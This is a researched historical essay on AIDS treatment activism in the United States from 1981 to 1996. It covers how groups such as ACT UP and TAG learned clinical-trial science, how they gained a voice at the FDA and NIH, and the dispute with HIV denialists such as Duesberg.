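# AIDS treatment activism: how lay experts changed clinical research, and what AI safety advocates can learn from it

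## AIDS, drug testing and the people who challenged it, 1981 to 1996

AIDS treatment activism was a campaign by people with AIDS and their allies to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs and how the US government approved them. It was strongest between about 1987 and the mid-1990s. Treatment activists were part of a larger AIDS movement that also worked on housing, prevention and civil rights. Most of them had no scientific training when they began, but by 1990 people with AIDS and their advocates sat on government advisory committees and advised on the design of drug trials, according to *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991), a conference summary for the Institute of Medicine. The sociologist Steven Epstein described the campaign in *Impure Science* (1996). In *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*,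 Eric Feldman wrote that the conflicts over drug trials and approval had "fundamentally transformed" how the US drug regulator worked. How much of that change the activists caused is still debatable.

More than half of the people diagnosed with AIDS died within two years, and a new drug took about ten years to get from the laboratory to the pharmacy. Most of what the activists asked for was a response to these two facts.

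### What the disease did

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that set off the rest of the immune response. *The Stages of HIV Infection*, published by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, describes three stages. In the first weeks, the virus multiplies fast and the person may have flu-like symptoms. The second stage usually lasts ten years or more without treatment, and many people have no symptoms while their CD4 count falls. A healthy person has between 500 and 1,600 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, according to *Stages of HIV*, a government fact sheet. Below about 200, the body can no longer fight off infections that a healthy immune system would contain, such as *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Doctors call these opportunistic infections, and they take hold in the third stage, AIDS.

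The official US definition of AIDS did not include the threshold of 200 cells until 1993, so for most of the period a diagnosis meant that someone was already seriously ill. The quiet stage also had a political effect. Once a blood test for HIV became available in 1985, people could learn that they carried the virus while they still had years of reasonable health in which to act.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published the first case reports in June 1981. The disease had a name within a year, and scientists had found the virus within two, as CDC's *HIV surveillance* (2011) recalls. Treatment came much more slowly. Of the people who received an AIDS diagnosis between 1981 and 1992, only 44 percent were alive two years later, by the count in CDC's *Epidemiology of HIV/AIDS*. CDC's *HIV/AIDS Surveillance Report* for the end of 2000 gives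 the following deaths among adults and adolescents with AIDS:

| Year | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 122 |
| 1983 | 1,480 |
| 1985 | 6,872 |
| 1987 | 16,167 |
| 1989 | 27,639 |
| 1991 | 36,635 |
| 1993 | 44,914 |
| 1995 | 50,260 |
| 1996 | 37,049 |
| 1997 | 21,188 |

The yearly figures add up to about 380,000 deaths from 1981 to 1996, counting everyone with a reported AIDS diagnosis who died of any cause. Most of the dead were young. By 1989 AIDS was probably the second most common cause of death among American men aged 25 to 44, ahead of heart disease, cancer, suicide and homicide, according to CDC's *Mortality Attributable to HIV Infection/AIDS*. Over the decade to 1990, gay and bisexual men accounted for 59 percent of the deaths, and women and heterosexual men who injected drugs for another 21 percent. The death rate among black Americans in 1990 was more than three times the rate among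 whites.

### How a drug reached patients

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the next year Congress required companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to show that their drugs worked. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* describes how this history made regulators more willing to hold back a useful drug than to risk approving a dangerous one.

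The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided whether a company could begin testing a drug in people and, later, whether the company could sell it. The FDA could not start or run trials itself, and Nichols records that government scientists were frustrated with advocates who thought it could. Public money for trials came from the NIH, mainly through its institute for infectious diseases, NIAID. In 1986 NIAID created the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network that ran most government trials of AIDS drugs and had grown to 47 university hospitals by 1990. Drug companies also ran their own trials. Activists who wanted a drug on sale sooner therefore had to press the FDA, while those who wanted researchers to study a different drug or admit different patients had to deal with NIAID, the ACTG or a company.

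A new drug went through laboratory and animal tests and then through three phases of testing in people. Nichols gives the usual sizes and durations around 1990:

- Phase 1 took about a year and up to 50 people, usually healthy volunteers. Its purpose was to find out what dose people could tolerate. With AIDS and cancer drugs, researchers might use patients instead.
- Phase 2 took two years or more and 100 to 300 patients, and produced the first serious evidence on whether the drug worked.
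- Phase 3 took about three years and anywhere from several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to reveal the rarer side effects.

After that the company sent the FDA an application, typically of 100,000 pages or more, and waited nearly three years for an answer.

Most phase 2 trials were randomised and controlled. In these trials, chance decides whether a patient gets the new drug or joins a control group, which gets either the standard treatment or a placebo, an inert substance made to look like the drug. If doctors chose, they might give the drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look better than it was. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking what, so that nobody's hopes affect the results. An outside panel reviews the data during the trial and can stop it early.

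Researchers must also decide which outcomes to measure. A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to the patient in itself, such as death or a new AIDS-defining illness. Trials with clinical endpoints tend to be slow because researchers have to wait until enough patients have fallen ill or died. A surrogate marker is a laboratory measure, such as the CD4 count, that researchers use in place of a clinical endpoint because it changes sooner, but a drug may improve the marker and do little for the patient.

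Statisticians had always known that randomisation posed a moral problem. Austin Bradford Hill, who helped establish the method in Britain, held that doctors could leave the choice of treatment to chance only if they truly did not know which was better. Jonas Salk opposed a placebo trial of his own polio vaccine, calling it a "fetish of orthodoxy", because he was already convinced that the vaccine worked and expected children in the placebo group to get polio. His opponents answered that without the trial neither doctors nor parents would have good reason to trust the vaccine. By the National Academies' account, this argument was decades old when AIDS arrived. AIDS added a large number of patients who wanted to take risks with unproven drugs, but Congress and regulators had written rules to protect people from those risks.

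### The first AIDS drug

AZT (azidothymidine, later called zidovudine and sold as Retrovir) began in 1964 as a possible cancer drug. In February 1985 scientists at the National Cancer Institute found that it strongly inhibited HIV. A phase 1 trial went well, and in February 1986 researchers began a phase 2 trial at 12 medical centres for the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome.

The trial enrolled 282 patients who either had AIDS and had been through *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, or had advanced AIDS-related complex, as doctors then called a condition that often came before AIDS. Patients were randomly assigned to receive AZT (145) or a placebo (137) every four hours for a planned 24 weeks. When the monitoring board reviewed the results in September, 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died. Opportunistic infections had developed in 45 patients on placebo and 24 on AZT, according to the trial's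 main report, *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987).

The trial stopped there, and the FDA agreed that it would be immoral to go on withholding AZT from the placebo group, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *FDA OKs AIDS Drug That Can Prolong Patients' Lives*. The decision is hard to fault, but it meant that only 27 of the 282 patients completed the full 24 weeks. The trial could therefore show that AZT kept people alive for some months, but very little about what happened after that.

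The drug also had severe side effects. A companion paper, *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987), reports that 24 percent of patients on AZT developed severe anaemia and 21 percent needed repeated blood transfusions, compared with 4 percent on placebo in each case. Within weeks, most patients on AZT also had abnormally large red blood cells, so a doctor who saw the blood results could probably have guessed who was taking the drug. That would be a serious weakness if the trial had been judged mainly by how well patients felt. It matters less for a count of deaths, though a doctor who guesses right may still treat the patient differently.

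Burroughs Wellcome applied for approval of AZT in December 1986, and the FDA granted it on 20 March 1987, in under four months and without a phase 3 trial. This first AIDS drug won approval on a clinical endpoint. The trial's monitoring board acted on the difference in outcomes, above all the deaths, and the Public Health Service's announcement, *Approval of AZT* (1987), justified approval by the drug's "demonstrated ability to improve the short-term survival" of certain patients. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet, in *BURROUGHS WELLCOME's RETROVIR REDUCTION IN AIDS OPPORTUNISTIC*, also named the trial as the basis for approval, and gave the estimated chance of surviving 24 weeks as 98 percent on AZT and 78 percent on placebo. (That gap is wider than the raw count of deaths suggests, most likely because the estimate allows for the many patients whom researchers had followed for less than 24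 weeks.) A National Academies slide deck, *Accelerated Approval*, attributed the decision instead to a rise in patients' CD4 cells, but the record from 1987 does not support that. CD4 counts did rise on AZT, but among the patients with AIDS they had fallen back to their starting level after 12 weeks. Approval on surrogate markers such as CD4 counts came later, and treatment activists took part in the debate over it.

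Burroughs Wellcome told Congress that AZT would cost a typical patient $7,000 to $10,000 a year, and defended the price partly by arguing that the drug would save on hospital bills. Within days, about 300 demonstrators blocked morning traffic on Wall Street, Time reported in *An Uproar over AIDS Drugs*. They objected to a price of around $8,000 a year and to the slow pace of the FDA. The agency had just approved AZT in close to record time, but to people who were ill, one drug in six years was too little. In September 1989 the company cut the price by 20 percent under pressure from activists, doctors and the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Manufacturer Reduces Price of AZT by 20%*. That would have brought a year's supply down to roughly $6,400.

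AZT turned out to be weaker than the trial had led people to hope. *When to start antiretroviral treatment* explains that the virus becomes resistant to AZT when patients take it alone, and that most of them then fall ill again. Later trials in people at an early stage of infection found no lasting benefit, according to *When to start antiretroviral therapy*. Effective treatment arrived only in 1995 and 1996, with new classes of drugs that doctors gave in combination, usually three at a time. Nearly all of the treatment activists' work falls into the nine years between AZT and these combinations, when there was enough progress to fight over but still no lasting treatment.

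### The groups

Volunteers set up Gay Men's Health Crisis (GMHC), the oldest of the main groups, in New York in 1982. It mostly looked after people who were ill, with a telephone hotline, practical help and later a newsletter on treatments. Project Inform, which Martin Delaney co-founded in San Francisco in 1985, passed on information about experimental drugs and lobbied for access to them. John James started *AIDS Treatment News* there in 1986, and many patients and doctors relied on the newsletter for reports of drugs still under study.

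ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, started in New York in March 1987 as a direct-action group that used demonstrations and civil disobedience, according to the New York Public Library's guide to the *Tony Davis ACT UP records*. Chapters in other cities followed. ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee studied virology and drug development, and many of its members saw effective medicine as the only real hope of ending the crisis. Their shorthand for the goal was "drugs into bodies", according to Fight Back's *Treatment and Data Committee*.

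In January 1992 several of the committee's members left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), a much smaller organisation that concentrated on research policy. By July it had published *AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), a study of the government's whole AIDS research programme. In it, TAG called on Congress to double the entire NIH budget, to $16 billion a year, and to put more of the AIDS money into basic research on how the virus causes disease.

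### Timeline

- **June 1981:** The CDC publishes the first reports of what doctors later call AIDS.
- **1986:** NIAID creates the ACTG. In September the monitoring board's findings bring the AZT trial to an early end.
- **March 1987:** Activists in New York found ACT UP, and on 20 March the FDA approves AZT.
- **October 1988:** ACT UP demonstrates at FDA headquarters. The same month the FDA announces a plan to let drugs for life-threatening diseases skip phase 3 if phase 2 shows that they improve survival or prevent irreversible harm.
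- **June 1989:** At the international AIDS conference in Montreal, ACT UP presents *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, with its demand for full voting seats on the bodies that run AIDS research.
- **October 1989:** NIAID sets up a second trials network, the Community Programs for Clinical Research on AIDS, to bring in community clinics and patients whom the university hospitals had missed.
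- **May 1990:** The government proposes a formal policy for the parallel track, a scheme to give unapproved drugs to patients who cannot join the trials.
- **1991:** The FDA approves didanosine (ddI), the second drug against HIV.
- **January 1992:** Former members of ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee form TAG.
- **December 1992:** The FDA issues its final rule on accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug on a surrogate marker if the company later confirms the benefit.
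- **1995–1996:** The FDA approves the first protease inhibitors, combination treatment spreads, and US deaths among adults and adolescents with AIDS fall from 50,260 in 1995 to 37,049 in 1996.

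## Lay expertise: how patients and activists learned the science

Treatment activists wanted a say in how researchers tested AIDS drugs, and they had to learn a good deal of medicine to get it. They acquired what sociologists call lay expertise, which is technical competence that people gain without formal credentials and that credentialed researchers accept as relevant. But researchers can ignore people who know a great deal, or listen to people who are badly wrong.

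In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) was mostly interested in how the activists' claims came to be accepted. He defined "credibility" as the capacity to win support for one's claims, to have them taken as authoritative, and to pass as the sort of person entitled to make them. By this definition, a claim can be credible without being true. That fits the rule of symmetry he followed, under which sociologists of science explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. He therefore had to explain the activists' success by what they did to make other people listen, rather than by whether they were right.

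For the book that followed, *Impure Science* (1996), Epstein read scientific articles, news reports, the gay press, government papers and the activists' own newsletters. He interviewed more than thirty researchers, activists and officials, many of them in 1993 and 1994, and attended conferences and demonstrations. This is good evidence of how activists gained access to researchers and officials, and of what those people thought of them. It is weaker evidence of how much the activists knew, because he didn't test their knowledge. His interviewees were also leading figures, so people who tried to learn the science and gave up are probably underrepresented. Epstein acknowledged his strong sympathies with the movement, though he gave plenty of space to its quarrels and mistakes.

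Epstein found four tactics by which activists gained credibility. They learned the language and culture of medical science, established themselves as the voice of people with AIDS, combined moral arguments with arguments about method, and took sides in existing disputes among experts. Epstein considered the first the most important, and the others do seem to depend on it, since it is hard to take a side in a dispute between statisticians without understanding it.

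### Starting from one trial

Patients and activists began learning the science outside the laboratory. In 1986 John James, the former computer programmer who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, warned his readers that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide". Buyers clubs imported unapproved treatments and distributed them to patients. According to Epstein, by 1988 the newsletters, clubs and activist groups often knew more about AIDS than the average doctor did. The director of one New York buyers club, who had trained as an opera singer, recalled that at first only about three doctors in the area would even acknowledge the club, but said that about ten now called every day for advice.

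To criticise a clinical trial, activists needed to know more than which drugs were available. They often began with a single protocol, the document that sets out who may enter a trial, what they will take and what the researchers will measure. Usually they chose a trial that patients were already thinking of joining. From there they worked back to how the drug acted, then to the biology they needed to understand that, and then to the companies, agencies and committees that decided which trials went ahead. The activist G'dali Braverman called this approach "ass-backwards", because medical students learn the biology first and see a protocol years later.

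In the AZT trial of 1986, for example, patients took a capsule every four hours, and anyone who wondered why would have had to read about how fast the body clears the drug. Understanding what AZT was supposed to do meant learning that HIV uses an enzyme, reverse transcriptase, to copy its genes into DNA, and that AZT interferes with the copying. The trial admitted only people who were already seriously ill. Anyone who objected to that would have needed to find out who wrote the entry rules, and so to learn about the manufacturer, the FDA and, for government trials, the committees of the ACTG.

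This method is attractive because learners always know how they will use the biology they study. It also leaves gaps, because they don't look up a subject until a protocol requires it.

Mark Harrington, who became a leading member of ACT UP/New York's Treatment and Data Committee, had studied German critical theory at Harvard, waited tables in a coffee house and worked as a freelance writer. When he found ACT UP, he was writing scripts for a film company. The closest he had come to a scientific background was his father's subscription to *Scientific American*, which he thought had kept him from being afraid of the subject. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which ACT UP gave to its members.

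At her first meeting of ACT UP's treatment committee in San Francisco, Brenda Lein could not follow the acronyms. Another member, Hank Wilson, gave her a pile, about a foot high, of papers on a protein that makes the body produce more white blood cells. At first she did not understand a word. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, much like any other: "it's either surfing or it's medicine". Once she had learned the vocabulary, the rest frightened her less.

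Most of the leading activists taught themselves the science, with some help from experts. Iris Long had worked for twenty years as a pharmaceutical chemist before she joined ACT UP/New York, where she taught new recruits. Andy Zysman, an emergency doctor, worked on AIDS-related cancers with ACT UP in San Francisco. Activists also went to scientific conferences and asked sympathetic researchers questions. Later recruits also had to teach themselves, and one of them, Derek Link, described the training programme as "sink or swim".

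Project Inform tried to teach a simpler skill to many more people. In its October 1987 newsletter, it advised readers how to judge a claim about a new treatment without relying on personal testimonials. They should ask whether any formal data existed, who had done the research and where it had appeared. They should also ask how many people had been studied, what comparison the researchers had used, how they had measured the effect, and whether there was a plausible account of how the drug worked. These are much the same questions a doctor would ask when reading a journal article, and Epstein was struck by how conventional they were.

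### What the knowledge bought

Once activists could discuss viral assays and survival curves, researchers found them hard to ignore. Epstein attributed this to the researchers' own norm of judging an argument on its merits, whoever makes it, which meant they owed an answer to anyone who could put an objection in the right terms. Lein used to walk into meetings with a mohawk, a ratty jacket and seven earrings in one ear, and could see people dismissing her as a street activist who knew nothing. When she spoke, they tended to take her concerns seriously, if reluctantly, and respond to them, though her fluency did not make them agree with her.

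She also learned from it what she could ask for. Some years later Lein sat in on an early meeting between breast cancer activists and drug company scientists. The scientists said that trial protocols were confidential, which Lein considered a plain lie. She worried that the breast cancer groups were copying the outward forms of AIDS activism, such as community advisory boards, before they had the knowledge that made those boards useful.

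Several senior researchers told Epstein how good the best activists had become. Louis Lasagna of Tufts University, an authority on clinical trials, chaired a government committee on the approval of cancer and AIDS drugs in 1989. He remembered that about fifty activists dangled watches in front of him to show that time was running out, and that those from New York seemed to have read everything he had written and "quoted whatever served their purpose". Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, said that some activists had "no idea what the hell they're talking about" and that others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists.

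At his first ACTG meeting, Harrington lectured the researchers on cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can blind people with AIDS. Douglas Richman, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, and a member of the ACTG, said he would have punished a medical student for a lecture that inaccurate. By 1994, Richman called Harrington a very sophisticated and important contributor.

This praise may not be entirely sincere, since researchers had reasons to be polite about people who could fill the street outside with demonstrators. Epstein accepted that it might be flattery, but answered that the researchers then at least thought the activists worth flattering. That is a fair point about the activists' credibility, but it doesn't show that they were competent. Richman's story is better evidence because its first half is so unflattering. It also suggests that Harrington learned partly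 by making mistakes in front of people who could recognize them.

The activists who learned the science started with advantages. Most of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class, well-educated men, like most of the researchers they dealt with. Jim Eigo, a New York activist with a background in the arts, described his colleagues as displaced intellectuals from other fields. Gay communities in the big cities also included many doctors, nurses and scientists, and already had organisations through which people could find one another. The AIDS case therefore shows that a confident humanities graduate with a strong enough motive can learn enough virology in about two years to be useful, but it shows much less about people without long training in reading and arguing about difficult texts.

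Activists who learned the science had set out to close the gap between scientists and everyone else, but they also created a gap between themselves and other activists. In a study of ACT UP/New York that Epstein cites, Gilbert Elbaz distinguished "lay expert" activists from "lay lay" ones.

### Experience, conversation and contribution

Some sociologists think the phrase "lay expertise" conflates things that should be kept separate. The medical sociologist Lindsay Prior argued in 2003 that patients know a great deal about their own circumstances and may learn enough to challenge a doctor on a point or two. But experience alone is rarely enough to understand what causes a disease or how to manage it, because it is knowledge of one case. A man who took AZT in 1987 and felt better could not tell whether the cause was the drug, his pneumonia treatment or luck. The placebo group in the 1986 trial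 allowed researchers to distinguish the drug's effect from other causes.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, objected to the phrase "lay expertise" for a different reason. They called it an oxymoron, since a layman is by definition not an expert. They argued that people with real technical skill but no degree are simply experts, and proposed calling them "experience-based experts". They stressed that such people are found in small specialist groups, not spread through the population. Their practical worry was that sociologists had shown that people other than certified scientists have useful knowledge, but had not explained where that knowledge stops, which left no reason to consult any one member of the public before any other.

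Collins and Evans start by splitting expertise into two kinds. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about a science with the people who do it, and contributory expertise is the ability to add to the science. A person can have the first without the second, as a good science journalist or a sociologist of physics may. The reverse also happens, as in one of the cases they re-examined, Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from Chernobyl had contaminated their land. The farmers knew things about their hills and flocks that the government's scientists needed and did not have, but the two groups could hardly talk to each other.

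AIDS patients gained real knowledge from experience, mostly about what it was like to be ill and what people in their position would put up with. Lein was acquiring interactional expertise when she read through her foot-high stack of paper. Prior's objection does not apply to her, because she did not claim that being ill had taught her about the protein.

In virology and immunology, activists could follow the work and ask awkward questions about it, but they did not do the research themselves. In trial design, the best of them probably did have contributory expertise. They published arguments in scientific journals, worked with statisticians on entry rules, and knew which trials patients would refuse to join or would quietly sabotage. Epstein found that activists had far more influence on clinical research than on basic research, as one would expect if their expertise differed in this way.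 Patients' behavior affects whether a clinical trial works, since they may drop out if they suspect they are on placebo.

Learning the science can also distance activists from the experience of other patients. John Phair, a former chair of the ACTG's executive committee, said that activists had given researchers great insight into which studies were feasible. He added that some had become so sophisticated that they forgot an idea might not appeal to patients. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who went on to medical school, said that she could do good work only if she had people around her who did not know what she knew.

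Collins and Evans's objection to the term "lay expertise" is logical, but the term is still useful because patients and activists had to deal with their lack of credentials every time they entered a meeting.

### The people who denied that HIV causes AIDS

Outsiders who believed that HIV did not cause AIDS are a harder test of the concept of lay expertise. They too read the journals and accused the medical establishment of arrogance.

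The leading figure among those who denied that HIV causes AIDS was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley. He was a member of the National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV was not the cause of AIDS. Epstein recounts that other scientists ignored the article until a group of lay supporters got it into the newspapers. The publicity helped Duesberg get space in *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which made him more credible to journalists. Some of his ideas had circulated earlier among lay writers such as John Lauritsen, whom he cited in his footnotes.

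In 1991 a former Harvard professor, Charles Thomas, organised a short letter calling for an independent reappraisal of the evidence on HIV. By June 1992 it had 53 signatures, including 12 from people with medical degrees and 25 from people with doctorates. *Nature*, *Science*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* all refused to print it. The group received friendly press coverage as victims of censorship because of the refusals.

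In 1991, a ranking of the two sets of outsiders by credentials would have put Duesberg well ahead of Harrington. Fluency would not have distinguished them either. Looking at whom the researchers accepted would not have helped much, because they had not accepted the treatment activists at first, and a dissenter can always say that he will be accepted later. Collins and Evans discuss a version of this problem, which they call the "expert's regress". Critics told them that the real experts can be identified only after the dispute is over. They replied that governments have to choose their advisers before then, so somebody has to try to identify the experts earlier.

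Each person's field of experience is a useful but limited test of their credibility. Robert Gallo, one of the scientists who had identified HIV, applied this test to Duesberg, who was not an epidemiologist or a physician and, as far as Gallo knew, had never worked with HIV or on any human disease. But Gallo was defending his own discovery, Duesberg knew a great deal about retroviruses, and by this test Harrington had no relevant experience.

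A better test is whether people hold their own claims to the standard they demand of others. Duesberg rejected HIV as the cause of AIDS on the principle that correlation does not prove causation, and he insisted that his opponents run controlled long-term studies. By 1992 he was arguing that recreational drugs and AZT caused most AIDS in the United States and Europe. His evidence was that drug use had risen at about the same time as AIDS and was common in the same groups. He had run no controlled studies himself. The drug theory did not fit people who had caught the disease from blood transfusions or haemophilia treatment, so he explained their cases separately. Even Epstein, who was committed to treating both sides alike, concluded that Duesberg's case failed by Duesberg's own standard.

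A careful reader could have caught the mistake in one of Duesberg's arguments at the time. Of 308 Australian AIDS patients taking AZT, 172 had developed a new AIDS-related illness within 48 weeks. Duesberg inferred that AZT causes AIDS in less than a year, much faster than the ten years that HIV supposedly needs. But these patients already had AIDS, so he should have compared them with AIDS patients who were not taking the drug. The 1986 trial had made that comparison and found about half as many opportunistic infections on AZT as on placebo, and its result had been in print for five years. A reader who asked Project Inform's questions about numbers and comparisons would have found the mistake, although its questions about who did the research and where it appeared would have led the same reader to trust Duesberg.

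Treatment activists sometimes failed this test too. They could be careless about evidence when they wanted a drug badly enough. Martin Delaney of Project Inform argued against Duesberg partly on the ground that Duesberg had no personal ties to the people who were dying, which has no bearing on what a virus does. The deniers were also right that AZT was toxic, and it did turn out to be much weaker than doctors had hoped. The case against Duesberg was harder to make in 1987, when he offered criticism but no theory of his own. Scientists could not yet explain how HIV destroyed the immune system, and Epstein argues that they had become certain about the virus before all the evidence was in.

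The two groups do seem to differ in how they responded to correction. Harrington gave a bad lecture to people who knew more than he did, and his later lectures were better. Treatment activists worked for years beside researchers and statisticians who could show them their mistakes, and many activists changed their minds about what counted as good evidence. Duesberg changed his explanation of what caused AIDS several times between 1987 and 1992, but never his view that HIV was not the cause. This difference is a matter of degree and takes some years to observe, so it would have been of limited use to an official deciding in 1988 whom to invite to a meeting.

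In the late 1990s, ACT UP San Francisco became known for denying that HIV causes AIDS and for urging people not to take the drugs designed to attack the virus. This was clearly wrong even at the time, since those drugs had helped to cut American AIDS deaths by more than half in two years. Most of the city's treatment activists, Lein among them, had long been working in a separate chapter, ACT UP/Golden Gate, which eventually changed its name to avoid confusion between the two. The deniers had kept the original movement's slogans and street tactics. Some of them had HIV themselves, and could claim as good a right as anyone to speak for patients.

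## Representation: who spoke for patients and what gave them a hearing

Treatment activists, even those with HIV, had to convince researchers and officials that they spoke for people with AIDS. In Epstein's account, this was the second of the four tactics that gave them credibility. Others could always dispute the claim, because activists, people with HIV and people in drug trials were groups that only partly overlapped.

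### Why researchers had to deal with activists

A clinical trial needs people who will join it and follow the protocol for months, and researchers could not force anyone to do either. Patients who disliked a trial could stay away, or join and quietly take other drugs. Activists had some influence over both decisions because many patients learned about experimental drugs from activist newsletters. Activists could also warn researchers which trial conditions patients would refuse.

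Epstein argued that once activists had a near monopoly on saying what patients wanted, researchers had to go through them to enroll enough patients in a trial and keep it running. He called them an "obligatory passage point", Bruno Latour's term for a person or group whom others must deal with to reach their own goals.

Activists could make little use of the threat of a boycott, because a trial was the only way for many patients to get a new drug, and everyone with HIV needed the results. Epstein therefore called the relationship between activists and researchers symbiotic. Researchers probably had less to fear from an organised boycott than from hundreds of people separately deciding to stay away or break the trial rules. Activists could offer to help prevent this. As brokers, they were useful to both patients and researchers, but gained nothing if the two sides could not agree.

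Anthony Fauci, who controlled NIAID's AIDS programme, explained the arrangement to Epstein in practical terms, saying that his institute needed "a feel for what would play in Peoria", meaning what ordinary people would accept. *History of CABs and HIV Activism* (Campbell and Siskind, 2024) quotes his memoir, in which he called opening the door to activists one of his best administrative decisions. By his account, they helped make trials easier on participants without making the results less useful. He wrote this more than thirty years later, when many of his old opponents had become his public defenders, so he may have remembered the decision as easier than it was.

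Activists could also organize large street protests, which gave them a second kind of power that didn't depend on whether the protesters had HIV.

### The FDA, October 1988

On 11 October 1988 more than 1,000 people surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and tried to shut it for the day. They came from 15 states, and police arrested 176 of them, according to a newspaper report that month, *1000 Challenge FDA; 176 Arrested* (1988). Organisers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices* put the crowd at between 1,100 and 1,500, and the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* gives about 1,500. The protest was ACT UP's first national action, and members from around the country had formed a separate coalition, ACT NOW, to run it.

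The protesters wanted the FDA to approve drugs as soon as there was evidence that they were safe and some reason to think they worked. They wanted an end to double-blind trials with placebos, and proposed testing new drugs against existing or other experimental ones. They also asked for a wider range of patients in trials and for insurers to pay for experimental treatment. The FDA could grant only part of this, since it did not run trials or regulate insurers.

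Organisers prepared both the demonstrators and the press. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) describes a handbook of more than forty pages that explained the FDA's approval process to demonstrators. Journalists got a press kit in advance. Protesters lined up with placards naming their home states so that reporters could find someone from their own state to interview. Peter Staley, a 27-year-old former bond trader with AIDS, climbed the front of the building and taped up a banner with ACT UP's slogan, "Silence = Death". He appeared on CNN the same day, where the conservative host Pat Buchanan told him that a person with AIDS ought to be able to take whatever drug gave him hope.

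Before the protest, the FDA would not discuss giving patients access to an experimental drug that ACT UP wanted. Within days, it agreed to a meeting, according to Michigan Public's *How To Demand A Medical Breakthrough*. Within the week it also announced its plan to let some drugs for life-threatening diseases skip the last phase of testing. Martin Delaney of Project Inform said activists "got a nickel when we needed a dollar". Officials must have been working on the plan before the protest, since an agency can hardly draft one in a week, although WETA presents it as a result of the protest. The protest may have affected when they announced the plan, and more plausibly affected whom they talked to afterwards.

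Researchers went on running placebo trials after the protest, and the FDA's final rule on accelerated approval came more than four years later. Staley was therefore being generous when he said in 2023 that the FDA had given in to almost all of the demands within nine months.

### The NIH, May 1990

By the time ACT UP demonstrated at the NIH, its leaders were having dinner with Anthony Fauci, the man they were demonstrating against. According to Bernard's *Three decades before coronavirus, Anthony Fauci took heat from AIDS protesters*, Fauci attended an ACT UP meeting in October 1989. Afterwards, members of the Treatment and Data Committee began meeting him and his deputy, Jim Hill, over dinner at Hill's house on Capitol Hill. They wanted voting seats on all the scientific committees that set NIAID's research agenda. Fauci was in favour, but researchers who disliked ACT UP's tactics resisted.

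After months of promises without action, Staley told Fauci at a dinner in March 1990 that ACT UP was going to hold a huge demonstration in front of his building. Fauci tried to talk him out of it. Staley added that he intended to get arrested.

Nearly 1,000 people came to the NIH campus in Bethesda on 21 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demonstrators Demand More AIDS Research* (1990). Police arrested about 60 of them there and another 21 protesters several miles away, where they had taken over the office of Daniel Hoth, the head of NIAID's AIDS division. The protesters wanted Congress to double the NIH budget so that AIDS research would not have to compete with research on other diseases. They also demanded more work on opportunistic infections and more women, children and members of minorities in trials. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Storm the NIH* also lists demands for seats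 on the research committees and for an end to the concentration on AZT.

Staley's group carried coloured smoke bombs on poles, and another protester carried a model of Fauci's head on a stick. Staley climbed onto the overhang at the front of Fauci's building, and police pulled him down and handcuffed him. As an officer led him through the ground floor, they met Fauci, who had come down to check that Staley was not hurt. In public, however, Fauci called the protest "interesting theater" that was "not helpful", and worried that it would turn more scientists against giving activists a place on the committees.

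In June, at the international AIDS conference in San Francisco, Fauci told Mark Harrington that the ACTG would let activists in. Treatment Action Group's *HIV Research Advocacy* (2021) credits the May protest with creating the ACTG's community advisory body. But NIH's *ACTG Highlights* (1990), which NIAID staff prepared that May, describes a working group of patients' representatives that the ACTG had set up in January. Together with the dates in Campbell and Siskind's history, it gives this order of events:

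| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1989 | ACT UP demands full voting members on every body that makes decisions about AIDS research |
| November 1989 | ACT UP/New York attends an ACTG meeting uninvited |
| January 1990 | The ACTG sets up a Patient Constituency Working Group of 22 people |
| March 1990 | The ACTG invites community representatives to its meeting |
| May 1990 | The working group's proposals are due before the ACTG's executive committee; ACT UP demonstrates at the NIH |
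| June 1990 | Fauci tells Harrington that activists will have a place in the ACTG |
| July 1990 | The Community Constituency Group, with 22 members, attends as a formal part of the ACTG |

The process had been under way since January, so the May protest cannot have started it. The protest may have stopped the ACTG from delaying or weakening the proposals, as activists feared it would after months of waiting. Activists had their formal place two months after the protest, so it either did not do the damage Fauci expected or did not do enough to keep them out.

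The protests frightened some researchers. David Barr, a lawyer who worked on treatment policy for Gay Men's Health Crisis and was active in ACT UP, recalled in *Storming Montréal’s Palais de Congrès, and Makeshift Battle Stations* (2002) that some researchers at the San Francisco conference walked around with armed bodyguards. He thought this an overreaction, since the only people ever hurt at the demonstrations were demonstrators. An introduction to his memoir mentions rumours of death threats and describes researchers presenting their data from behind a translucent shield.

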